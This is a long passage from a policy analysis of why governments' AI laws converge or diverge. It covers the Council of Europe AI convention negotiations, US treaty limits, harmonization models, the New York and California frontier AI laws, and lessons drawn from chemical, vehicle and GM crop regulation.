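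Member governments then narrowed the mandate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) limited the Commission to matters on which only the EU can act. It also offered two ways to deal with national security, which the first draft of the convention covered but the AI Act did not. Under Option A, the decision would state that national security belonged to the member states. Under Option B, the Commission would try to keep national security out of the convention by matching its scope to the AI Act's.

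The Council of the European Union's November 2022 decision largely followed Option A's wording. Under the decision, national security remained each member state's responsibility, and the Commission had to cooperate closely with members where they shared powers. The finished convention nevertheless excludes national security activities, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its proposal to ratify it. The mandate may not fully explain that exclusion, because other governments may have wanted it too.

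The Commission had limited power by Nicolaïdis's three measures. The AI Act reduced its flexibility. The Commission had little autonomy because it had to consult and regularly report to a working party of member governments, and because the Council could revise its instructions during the talks. Its authority was incomplete because the EU still had to approve the convention after the Commission finished negotiating.

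A restricted mandate did not prevent agreement in this case. The negotiators concluded the text on 17 May 2024, after about a year and a half, according to the Council of the European Union. But the treaty the governments agreed on left each party to decide how to deal with companies.

### The dispute over private companies

Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention had broad purpose clauses. The *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) aimed to make the design, development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, without distinguishing between public bodies and companies. The purpose clause in the December 2023 draft did not distinguish between them either.

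A later draft, published by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, did distinguish between public and private actors. Parties would have to apply the convention to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and to "address risks and impacts" from other private activity. The assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

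The final text keeps this distinction and lets each party choose between applying it directly to companies and taking other measures. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and the Council of Europe allows it to change the declaration later. A government can therefore join before deciding whether to pass a law for private developers.

This choice gave the EU only part of what the Commission had proposed. The EU could keep the AI Act and use it to apply the convention to companies in its own market, but it could not make other parties do the same. The result resembles Meunier's prediction for talks in which the EU asks others to change, although her model has one opponent and these talks involved dozens of governments. A stronger mandate would have let the Commission insist for longer, but other governments could still have refused.

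The convention also does not address the differences that matter most for frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that it contains no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it took on no such duties by doing so. Every signatory could ratify it without agreeing on a compute threshold or on whether officials may forbid a model's release.

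The Council of Europe counts all the G7 countries as signatories, presumably including France, Germany and Italy through the EU's signature. But in late October 2026, more than two years after the talks ended, Overheid.nl still listed only the EU's ratification. No state had ratified the treaty, and a negotiator cannot do that on a state's behalf. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

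### Starting rules or different aims?

If differences between existing rules explain parties' choices about how to cover companies, parties with laws for private AI developers should find direct application easier. The EU fits this explanation, since it could rely on the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures even though it is seeking to join the EU, which suggests that its choice had more to do with lacking the necessary law than with rejecting the EU's aims. A country at war may also have other reasons to avoid new duties for its companies.

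Norway fits an explanation based on rules less well, because it chose direct application on the day the treaty opened for signature without being an EU member. However, it adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area and could expect the AI Act to follow, so its choice does not rule out that explanation.

The dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that the EU and the United States disagreed simply because they started with different rules. When the Council authorized negotiations in November 2022, neither had a comprehensive AI statute, though the EU had relevant laws on product safety and services. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the European Parliament did not pass it until March 2024, two months before the negotiators finished. The Commission therefore had to protect a law that the EU intended to make, which was an aim as well as a rule.

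The convention and the AI Act also have different purposes. The Council of Europe explains that the convention is meant to protect people's rights and democratic government. It has no express rules on the AI market, while the AI Act sets rules for products and services sold in the EU. A government could support the convention's principles without wanting to copy the EU's rules for companies.

Both explanations predict what the United States would prefer. It had no general federal AI law for companies, which would have made direct application difficult, but perhaps it had no such law because its politicians did not want one. It has not yet declared which option it would take. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have.

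Existing and planned rules therefore explain how the EU negotiated and why it could ratify first. They explain less well why the treaty let every party choose between applying it directly to companies and taking other measures, since governments unwilling to bind companies would have wanted that choice anyway. A clearer test would be a government that already had strict laws for AI companies but still chose other measures. That would suggest different aims, because applying the treaty directly would have required little change.

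### What an American negotiator can promise

The United States signed the AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Presidents also make executive agreements without that vote, based on their own constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has given.

A president can promise that federal agencies will do things that existing laws and budgets allow. For example, the administration could agree to run joint tests with a foreign institute, share test results it is free to disclose, or warn another government about an AI incident. Talks such as the dialogue with China announced in September 2026 can produce such promises. The president can also offer to tighten or relax controls on chip exports, within the limits of the laws that authorize them.

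If a negotiator promised that no American company would release a powerful model without a licence, Congress would have to create the duty and the penalties and pay for the officials who review applications. The president could revoke the part of Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory licensing, but Congress would still have to pass the licensing law.

A US president cannot, on his own authority, order California or Illinois to change its AI law to fit an international promise. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the president could not, on his own, make an international court's judgment binding on state courts when the underlying treaties did not make it binding in domestic law. Congress can override state law within its constitutional powers, so a negotiator who promised a single American rule would usually need Congress to legislate.

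Promises that the president can keep without Congress may not last. The revocation of Executive Order 14110, for example, ended a reporting duty for developers of large models. A foreign government could reasonably refuse to pass a permanent law in return for an American order that the next president can cancel. The chance that Congress will say no may help an American negotiator resist a demand, but it also gives other countries less reason to trust that the United States will keep its side of a bargain.

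Congress can strengthen the negotiator's position before talks begin. For trade deals, it has used a procedure called fast track, under which it votes on a completed agreement without amending it. Meunier explains that this makes it harder to undo individual concessions. For AI, Congress could go further and pass a licensing law that takes effect only when another country adopts an equivalent one. The negotiator could then offer a promise that Congress had already approved, but lawmakers would first have to agree that they wanted licensing.

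## Do gaps close or widen without an agreement?

Governments keep changing their AI laws while they wait for mandates, negotiations and ratification votes. The gap between their laws may shrink because differences are expensive for companies and governments. It may also grow if governments expect to negotiate later and want the other side to make most of the changes.

### The paradox of harmonization

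In *The Paradox of Legal Harmonization*, Carbonara and Parisi (2005) studied countries that can influence their own adjustment costs. Cooperation usually reduces legal differences more than separate action does, though it rarely removes them completely. But Carbonara and Parisi found that countries able to lower their adjustment costs before cooperating may raise them instead, and can then end up with less harmonization than countries that act separately.

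Suppose States A and B plan to choose the pair of laws that puts the smallest total burden on them. The state that finds change easier will have to move further. Each state therefore has a reason to make change harder for itself before the talks, for example by requiring a referendum on any new AI treaty. If both do this, the best agreement still available will close less of the gap between their laws.

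A numerical example using the model by Crettez and colleagues can illustrate this, although the figures are not Carbonara and Parisi's. The starting gap is 5, the cost of difference rises with the square of the gap, and coordination is free. Each state's adjustment weight is 1 unless the state raises it to 2.5.

| Situation | Gap left | State A's cost | State B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate action, both weights 1 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
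| Agreement, both weights 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Agreement, State A raises its weight | 1.32 | 2.25 | 4.33 |
| Agreement, both raise their weights | 1.92 | 4.81 | 4.81 |

If only State A raises its weight, it moves about 1.1 units under the agreement instead of 2, and State B moves 2.6. If both states raise their weights, the remaining gap is 1.92, wider than the 1.67 that would remain if they acted separately with their original weights. The prospect of an agreement creates the temptation to raise weights. If the states were acting separately, State A would only hurt itself by doing so, increasing its cost from 2.78 to 3.04.

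In this example, the two states won't necessarily obstruct each other. If State A knows that State B has raised its weight, State A does better by keeping its own at 1. Both are likely to raise their weights only if each expects the other to give way. State A's advantage also depends on an agreement that covers the laws but not the obstacles to changing them, and doesn't require State A to compensate State B for moving further.

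Crettez and colleagues accept that the paradox matters in a single negotiation. But they argue that countries that deal with each other repeatedly would plausibly cooperate on adjustment costs too, since some of these costs come from laws, such as referendum requirements. States A and B could promise at their first meeting not to add new hurdles before the second.

This reply is an argument, not a result of the model, which leaves out the choice of adjustment costs for simplicity. It also fits poorly with the model's assumption that governments look only one period ahead, because such a government has no reason to give up an advantage now for better cooperation later. Leaders negotiating over AI could also lack that reason if they expect to leave office before the next round. State B would notice a new referendum requirement, but it might not notice that State A's regulator had bought a reporting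 system that works only with State A's rules.

### Convergence without a treaty

Governments may also bring their laws together without planning to. *On the dynamics of legal convergence* (Crettez, Deffains and Musy, 2013) found that countries acting separately can converge in the long run through small changes, because each wants to reduce the cost of difference. If the costs of differing and of changing the law are both squared and weighted equally, a gap of 5 would shrink to about 1.67 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.19 after three. But the model leaves out objections of principle, which might keep a government that opposes licensing from ever taking the first step.

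*Harmonization...What Else?* (Maggi and Mrázová, 2024) allows for such preferences. In its model, countries want different product standards, and firms pay fixed costs when standards differ. For example, if State B requires its own safety tests, a developer pays for them once, whether it has a thousand customers there or ten million. State B can spare developers this cost by adopting State A's rule, and it has more reason to do so if its market is small and the developer might otherwise stay away.

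Maggi and Mrázová conclude that countries can arrive at the same rules without an agreement, and that this "spontaneous" harmonization may be inefficient. When it is, an agreement could be more useful for protecting differences than for removing them.

Here is one way this could happen, using an example that is not from their model. Suppose a developer would have to spend $6 million to meet State B's own rule but would earn only $5 million there. The developer would stay out, so State B might copy State A's rule to get the product. If State B's own rule would have been worth $8 million more to its residents than State A's, copying wastes $2 million, which is the $8 million of lost protection minus the $6 million saved on compliance.

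For AI, the size of the fixed cost depends heavily on the rule. A second incident-report form costs a large developer almost nothing, so it puts little pressure on governments to agree on one. Training a separate model for one country would be extremely expensive, so differences in training rules create a much stronger reason to converge. Rules on what a chatbot may say fall in between, because a developer can often add a filter for one market without retraining the model. China's content rules could therefore remain different for a long time, even if rules on dangerous capabilities grew more alike.

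Maggi and Mrázová also find that an agreement tends to contribute less when countries sell each other similar products, and that under some conditions all it can do is help them coordinate. Trade in frontier models is more one-sided, since many countries use American models and few sell comparable ones to the United States. This finding is therefore a weak reason to dismiss an AI agreement.

### Could the EU set the rules for everyone?

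Companies may apply one government's rules everywhere because it is cheaper than maintaining several versions of a product. When the rules are the EU's, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. Only the de jure effect changes the gap between governments' laws, although copying EU law can be easier when companies already follow its standards.

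The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond its borders, requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict standards. Companies must also find it hard to move their business out of the EU's reach or to separate their European products from the rest. The EU's data protection law is the best-known digital example. Companies such as Apple and Google applied its standards globally, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

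*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined both channels while the AI Act was still a proposal. Crum describes Siegmann and Anderljung as particularly confident of the Act's influence abroad. The case for that influence is strongest for duties that apply before release. If a developer protects a model better against theft to satisfy the European Commission, the same protection covers the model it sells in Japan or Brazil.

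Companies can much more easily choose which countries to release a model in. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in a summary of their research that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. A company that can withhold a model from Europe does not have to follow European rules elsewhere.

Crum gives further reasons for doubt. AI's risks are less certain than those that data protection law addresses, and a few large companies may not dominate the AI market as much as they dominate internet platforms. The AI Act is also mostly procedural and leaves many details open. He expects governments to watch one another's experiments and copy what works, and the EU to learn from others too.

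Crum made this forecast in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Later laws fit the forecast fairly well. South Korea and three American states require developers to manage or disclose risks, as the EU does, but they did not adopt its lower compute threshold. These governments may have followed the companies' own policies rather than the EU's, since Anthropic said that California's law formalized what it and other developers were already doing.

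Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects that neither full harmonization nor complete isolation will come easily. When rules differ, companies can exploit the looser ones (regulatory arbitrage). Governments can respond by enforcing their own rules more aggressively, but this may split the market and force companies to make separate products. Countries with similar interests might then form clubs with common rules.

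Lancieri and his co-authors consider both a global regime and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of national power and industrial policy. They expect governments to keep control of computing infrastructure and training data but to cooperate where it benefits them. Their argument relies on a stylized game and historical examples, so it is more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for estimating their likelihood. If they are right that governments will cooperate in clubs, the United States and its allies could adopt similar safety rules while diverging further from China's.

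### How New York moved towards California

New York and California show how quickly two governments can align their AI laws without a treaty. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) covers the original New York bill, and Gluck (2026) compares SB 53 with the amended text.

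| | New York's original bill | California's SB 53 | New York's amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the compute cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
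| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | No such ban |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as large-scale harm | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same as California |
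| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |

New York copied much of California's law but kept its own shorter deadline, added a register of large developers and left out California's protections for whistleblowers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still describes New York's law as closely tracking California's, and *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

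Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There were also political reasons to align the laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. The legislative tracking company MultiState (2025) noted in October that more similar laws would help states answer the complaint that they were creating a patchwork of rules.

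The episode is consistent with Maggi and Mrázová's argument, since many of the same companies would have had to comply with both laws. But it is a poor guide to how fast countries will converge, because the two states share a federal constitution and a national market. New York also changed its law about three months after the governor signed it, before agencies and companies had much time to build systems around the original text.

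### Stronger or weaker safeguards?

The gap between New York and California shrank, but the effect on safety was mixed. New York added public reports on new models, required more detailed safety frameworks and lowered its threshold for large-scale harm, but it dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The ban would have made some releases illegal, though it was not licensing, because developers did not need approval in advance. The changes moved New York towards State B's approach in the earlier example.

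New York also gave up its broader rule on stolen weights. Before the amendments, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the bill closed a loophole in California's law, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. She argued that authorities need to know about stolen weights before anyone gets hurt, because the theft can lead to injuries. The amended law has the same loophole as California's.

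Convergence can also strengthen rules. Illinois later used the same template and added an annual independent audit. If California and New York copied the audit, all three states would have similar laws again, with a stronger safeguard.

Lancieri and colleagues worry that companies will push governments to harmonize around weak rules. Maggi and Mrázová examine a similar fear, that corporate lobbying for regulatory agreements will leave the public worse off, and their economic model gives it only limited support. That should not reassure a government much about AI safety, because their model concerns product standards in general, while an escaped or stolen AI model could harm people in countries that had no part in setting the rules.

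### What would a federal override do?

The US federal government has tried several times to limit state AI laws. A proposal in a 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years did not become law. That December, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. Congress had still not replaced the states' rules by early December of that year.

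If Congress overrode state AI laws, the differences among American states would shrink, but the effect on the gap with other countries would depend on what replaced those laws. If Congress imposed no duties of its own, American developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents under state law. The EU's duties would remain, so the international gap would widen.

If Congress instead applied the states' common template to the whole country, the United States would move closer to the EU on risk assessment and incident reporting, but the two would still differ on compute thresholds and powers to withdraw a model. The revised plan for the FRONTIER Act would let states keep laws stronger than the federal minimum. This could narrow the gap with the EU but leave some differences between Illinois and other states.

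A federal override of state law could narrow the international gap by weakening a safeguard. If Congress banned state audit requirements, Illinois' law would become more like the EU's and South Korea's, but outsiders would be less able to find out whether developers were following their own safety frameworks.

### Signs of strategic entrenchment

A government that makes its AI law harder to change may be preparing for negotiations, as in Carbonara and Parisi's paradox, or trying to make the law work. For example, staff, companies and courts come to rely on a new regulator, which makes the law harder to change even if nobody intended this. The difficulty of changing a law is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a bargaining strategy.

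Timing would be more informative. Suppose State A announced talks on licensing and then passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote to change its licensing rules, while leaving its other AI rules easy to amend. If State A had no domestic reason to treat licensing differently, a plausible explanation would be that it wanted leverage in the talks. Internal instructions describing the two-thirds rule as leverage, or an offer to repeal it in return for a concession from State B, would be stronger evidence.

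The recent changes to AI law do not clearly fit this pattern. New York made its law more like California's. The clause against mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 makes it only slightly harder to change course, because a later president can revoke it. A federal statute forbidding agencies to license models would fit better, especially if Congress passed it just before international talks on licensing.

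The EU's effort to protect its planned AI Act in the Council of Europe talks is harder to judge. The EU had proposed the Act before it authorized the talks, and the Act's main purpose was to regulate AI in the EU's own market. This suggests ordinary lawmaking, although European officials may also have welcomed the bargaining advantage.

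## What happened when other regulators started from different rules?

Regulators of chemicals, cars and genetically modified crops also began international talks with different laws in place. The United States and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, agreed to accept each other's chemical test data but failed to create a common notice for new chemicals. Car-producing countries ended up with two treaties because they certify cars in different ways. Disagreement about risk probably contributed more to the transatlantic dispute over crops than existing rules did.

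### Two laws for new chemicals

The OECD talks on chemicals involved the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and the Sixth Amendment, a directive the Community adopted in September 1979. The table draws on a comparison in von Marschall's *OECD Efforts to Harmonize New Chemicals Testing* (1982).

| | United States | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must notify officials | Before manufacture | At least 45 days before marketing |
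| Tests on a new chemical | No general requirement, but the company must hand over any results it has | A fixed basic set |
| Who has to justify an exception | Officials, if they want a test | The company, if it wants to omit one |

The American law made it hard for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to order tests. The agency first had to find that it lacked enough information to judge the risk, which in many cases it could only know if it already had the test results. By 1982, companies had filed about 1,650 notices. The EPA had formally ordered tests in nine cases, and companies had run tests after informal talks in about 80 more.

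In March 1981, the OECD's governing Council issued a draft decision that would have required every member to assess new chemicals using a minimum set of test data. The set included data on toxicity, harm to fish and algae, and how easily a chemical breaks down.

The Community would have had to add only a few tests to its own list, while the United States would have had to rewrite the testing provisions of its law, including a clause that stopped the EPA from requiring tests on chemicals merely because they were new. Von Marschall called this a fundamental change of policy.

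The American practice of notifying officials before manufacture would have made the tests more expensive. According to an industry official, companies marketed only 25–30% of the chemicals they notified officials about. If they had to test every chemical before making it, at $50,000 each (a figure within both the OECD's and the industry's estimates), they would spend about $170,000 to $200,000 for each chemical that reached the market. Half the chemicals on the American market in 1980 had annual sales of $50,000 or less. Congress could have cut the cost by requiring the tests just before marketing, but officials would then have had no test data on some chemicals that workers were already handling.

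### A weaker agreement on notification

After the Reagan administration rejected the compromise on tests, the United States proposed at least three interpretive statements meant to let countries keep their existing laws. Other members rejected them all. In June 1982, an informal proposal began to circulate that would turn the required set of tests into a recommendation. Von Marschall thought American officials had written it.

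Urpelainen writes that the OECD Council could not pass a decision without the United States. In December 1982 the Council passed one that was much weaker than the draft. The binding part of OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Minimum Pre-Marketing Set of Data* (1982) requires only that "sufficient information" be available before a chemical goes on the market. The list of tests "can serve as a basis" for an assessment. Governments may consider economic factors case by case and omit or replace tests if they can justify it. A few months earlier, von Marschall had predicted that any final text would be broad enough to let both sides keep their laws unchanged.

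Confidentiality was another obstacle. A common notice would have required governments to share companies' confidential information, which officials can't do if their country's law forbids it. Urpelainen adds that the information would have been hard to contain, especially in European countries where industry associations take part in regulation. Test data was presumably less of a problem, because a company can give the same results to each regulator itself. The Council adopted a separate recommendation on companies' proprietary rights in July 1983, according to OECD's *Recommendation of the Council*.

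### Why governments could accept each other's test data

On 12 May 1981, the OECD Council decided that members must accept chemical test data from one another if the laboratory had followed OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. The principles set out how a laboratory should plan, run and record its tests. Each government could still decide which tests to require and whether to restrict a chemical.

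Before the talks, only the United States had rules of this kind. An American-led expert group based the OECD principles on regulations the US Food and Drug Administration had published in 1976. Neither side had to change a statute. Officials who spoke to Urpelainen emphasized the importance of a "clean slate".

In 1989, the OECD limited the duty to accept data to countries that monitor their laboratories through inspections and audits, according to the Government of Canada. Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join the arrangement. Members also used the shared methods for a project, agreed in 1987, to develop and share data on 1,000 chemicals that companies produce in large volumes. The project started slowly, partly because industry had too small a role, but by the end of 2004 members had agreed on assessments of close to 500 chemicals.

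In 2001, the OECD estimated that countries' acceptance of each other's data produced direct savings of $60 million a year. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* puts the yearly net benefit of its whole chemical safety programme at more than €300 million. The OECD was assessing its own work in both cases, but the arrangement has kept growing, which suggests that governments found it useful.

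### Agreeing before the rules set

Urpelainen attributes the two outcomes to lock-in, meaning that a rule becomes harder to change as agencies, firms and courts build on it. He recommends coordinating while the rules are still new, which he calls "preventive care".

In his model, governments choose domestic rules in the first period and negotiate over a common rule in the second. Suppose State A already has a format for AI safety reports and State B is about to choose between two formats, one of which is the same as State A's. Each state would gain 0.7 if the formats matched, and a state that changed an established format would lose 1. If State B knows which format State A uses, it will choose the same one.

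If State B has to guess, it will choose the wrong format half the time. Neither state will then switch on its own, so each gains only 0.35 on average. Even if one state can pay the other to switch, their combined gain averages 0.9, compared with 1.4 if State B had known which format to choose.

The difficulty of changing a rule later helps to protect the agreement. Once both states use the same format, a state that switched to another would lose 1 from switching, plus the 0.7 it gains from matching. Urpelainen concludes that governments that coordinate early do not need elaborate monitoring or courts to make one another comply. His interviewees said that joint inspections of laboratories had become less necessary over the years. But in 1989 the OECD made national monitoring a condition of the arrangement, so its members did not rely only on the difficulty of switching.

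According to Urpelainen, early coordination works only if governments foresee that they will want a common rule, their domestic rules are still open to change, and the benefits of a common rule are large enough to justify the effort. A government that can impose its own rule on everyone else has little reason to cooperate. Governments that coordinate early may also settle on a poor rule before anyone has tried a better one.

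They must also want roughly the same thing. In the example, State B does not care which format it uses. If it preferred the other format by more than 0.7, it would choose that format even if it knew that State A's was different, and neither better information nor an earlier meeting would change its choice.

The chemicals talks show that governments can miss the opportunity even when they know about it. The OECD talks began two years before the Community adopted the Sixth Amendment, so in principle the Europeans could have copied the American approach. But the European Commission had proposed tighter controls in 1974, and major member states, especially Germany and Britain, could not agree on them, while France was threatening to adopt a national policy. Pressure from the American law led to a European compromise, but Urpelainen finds that the members could agree only on terms that clashed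 with that law. The compromise left European and American rules further apart than the members' own positions had been.

### Did inherited rules cause the failure?

Urpelainen's explanation fits the two outcomes, but so does the simpler explanation that the Reagan administration disliked regulation. Accepting foreign test data saved companies money, while requiring a basic set of tests would have cost them money. An administration that wanted less regulation would have accepted the data and refused to require the tests even if American law had been easy to change.

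The change from President Carter to President Reagan offers some evidence for this view. Under Carter, EPA officials said they could require basic testing without amending the law, and the agency proposed a testing policy based on the OECD's list in the administration's last days. The Reagan administration rejected that policy. Although the statute had not changed, American officials came to argue that the OECD draft would require an amendment, which the EPA did not want. Von Marschall thought this later reading was probably correct, so there was a real legal obstacle, but the two administrations clearly differed in how much they wanted to overcome it.

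The law was also only five years old in 1981, and the EPA had hardly used its testing powers, so neither the agency nor companies could have built very much on them. The difficulty of getting an amendment through Congress and an administration that did not want one explain the American refusal better than years of investment do.

Because governments also held stronger views about notification than about laboratory practice, Urpelainen relies on his interviews to show that incompatible laws played a part as well. (Two sentences in his chapter swap the abbreviations for the two sets of talks, so they seem to contradict the rest of his argument.)

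*Creating Regulatory Harmony* pays more attention to interest groups, examining how American regulators, industry associations and environmental groups took part in making the OECD's testing standards. Elliott and Pelkmans (2015), in *Greater TTIP Ambition in Chemicals*, criticize later US–EU talks for concentrating on differences in procedure instead of the level of protection each system provides. If they are right, laws that look incompatible may protect people about equally well, and negotiators who compare only the procedures will overestimate the gap.

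Shared test methods did not stop EU and American chemical rules from diverging when the two governments' aims did. The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, required companies to register some 30,000 existing chemicals within 11 years. The Bush administration and the chemical industry had campaigned to change it. Urpelainen attributes REACH mainly to a shift in European preferences and treats American lock-in as a secondary cause of the split. REACH also exempted product chemistry tests from the OECD's laboratory rules, a decision that an EPA official said had "shocked" American regulators.

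In the chemicals case, governments found it easier to agree on how to carry out a test than on whether the law should require it. It probably helped that the rules were new and that preferences were weak, but we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

### Two ways to certify a car

A 1958 UN agreement requires countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation to accept type approvals that other members grant under it (United Nations, 1959). To get an approval, a manufacturer has an independent laboratory test a vehicle or part, and a public authority decides based on the laboratory's report. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own products, and no official has to approve them before sale.

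The German car industry association, VDA, describes this difference as a fundamental bar to the US joining the 1958 agreement. That may be too strong, because the agreement mentions self-certification as an alternative way of applying UN regulations. But American manufacturers would still have a practical problem, because they have no official approval from home to show a foreign authority.

In 1998, governments created a second agreement that avoids the problem. Its members can adopt common technical requirements, called global technical regulations, without accepting each other's approvals. Germany and the United States could then use the same brake test, but a German authority would approve the brakes before sale, while an American manufacturer would certify its own.

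The 1998 agreement attracted the United States and China but has produced fewer regulations. VDA counted 13 on an undated page, and the numbering had reached at least 20 by December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The administrative committee of the 1958 agreement submitted a draft numbered 185 in July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). These numbers imply about 0.7 regulations a year under the 1998 agreement and 2.7 under the 1958 agreement. The rates are only a rough guide to progress, because regulations vary in scope and some may no longer be in force.

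A global regulation also has no effect until members put it into national law. Members have to report each year on whether they have done so, and the agreement's executive committee has had to repeat its request for these reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has kept several of its own standards on a list of candidates for future global regulations. Standards drop off the list after five years unless a government renews them. In September 2025, the US asked to keep its standards for lamps, brakes, tyres and child seats, among others, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The lamp standard had already come up for renewal in 2020.

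European rules also limited what negotiators could accept. The European Commission (1999) proposed that the Community vote against any global regulation that had not gone through its own approval procedure.

The difference in certification explains why the second agreement lacks mutual recognition, but it explains the slow pace less well. Manufacturers gain less from a common regulation if they still have to satisfy each country's procedure separately, so they have less reason to press for one. The United States also has such a large car market that foreign manufacturers will meet its standards anyway, which reduces its incentive to change them. Nobody can tell from the number of regulations alone which reason mattered most.

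### The same text for driverless cars

In June 2026, the UN forum that runs both agreements adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of the two agreements voted separately on identical rules. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote, which was unanimous. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement.

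The regulation's content is closer to AI safety law than that of most car regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must have a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case. After the vehicles go on sale, it must keep monitoring them and report what it finds.

The driverless rules fit Urpelainen's theory fairly well. The technology was new, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as preventing fragmented national approaches. Work began under a framework document from 2019. GlobalAutoRegs records that by March 2022, expert groups had written guidelines suitable for members of both agreements. The European Commission said at the time that it was already using the same concepts to draft EU law, so a domestic rule and the international one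 developed together.

But when the forum started, the big economic regions were already following their own approaches, and China has written its own binding national standard, which sets clearer minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, according to the Chinese state media report *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). Manufacturers were also pushing for a common rule because they feared that other countries would shut out vehicles built for one market. Their interest in larger sales could explain the agreement even without early coordination.

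The old gap in certification also remains. Members of the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals of driverless vehicles, while members of only the 1998 agreement will not have to. Governments wrote one text for a new technology in about seven years but kept the two systems for applying it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework.

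### Genetically modified crops

In 1986, the United States decided to regulate genetically modified crops mainly through its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In 1990, the European Community adopted a separate law for genetically modified organisms, which required official consent before anyone released one. Farmers began planting these crops on a large scale only in the mid-1990s, so both sides had chosen their rules before a large industry depended on them.

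The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals. The panel did not decide whether the products were safe, and the two sides never agreed on common rules.

Urpelainen mentions this case only briefly, as an example of where his own advice would fail. He doubts that Europeans and Americans would have fully harmonized their rules even if neither side had already had any, because they saw the risks differently and their farm lobbies wanted different things.

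The EU's pause in approvals supports him. European officials had already approved crops under an existing law. They stopped when public opinion and several member governments turned against the technology, and the EU did not replace the law until 2001. Attitudes changed before the law did, so inherited rules cannot be the main reason for the pause.

Existing institutions still made the dispute harder to settle. The European system required an official decision on each product, which gave opponents a chance to block it. American farmers who had planted the new varieties stood to lose export sales if the US government accepted stricter rules. Some critics also suspected the EU of protecting its own farmers. These explanations can all be partly true, but making the rules easier to change would not have persuaded a government that considered the crops unsafe.

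Urpelainen describes a similar problem in the transatlantic dispute over growth hormones in beef, in which each side cared more about the precedent than about the beef. The Europeans feared that a concession would weaken their right to regulate health and the environment, while the Americans feared that accepting the European ban would encourage other countries, such as Japan, to restrict imports.

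### What carries over to AI licensing and reporting

Governments could begin by agreeing on the parts of AI regulation that resemble laboratory practice: how to test for dangerous capabilities, what records evaluators must keep, and how to describe results. State A could then use the results to decide whether to grant a licence, while State B required the developer to publish them. Governments already rely on one another's inspections of medicine factories in a similar way. The chemicals talks suggest that agreeing on testing would be much easier than agreeing on whether a developer needs permission, which a common test method would not settle.

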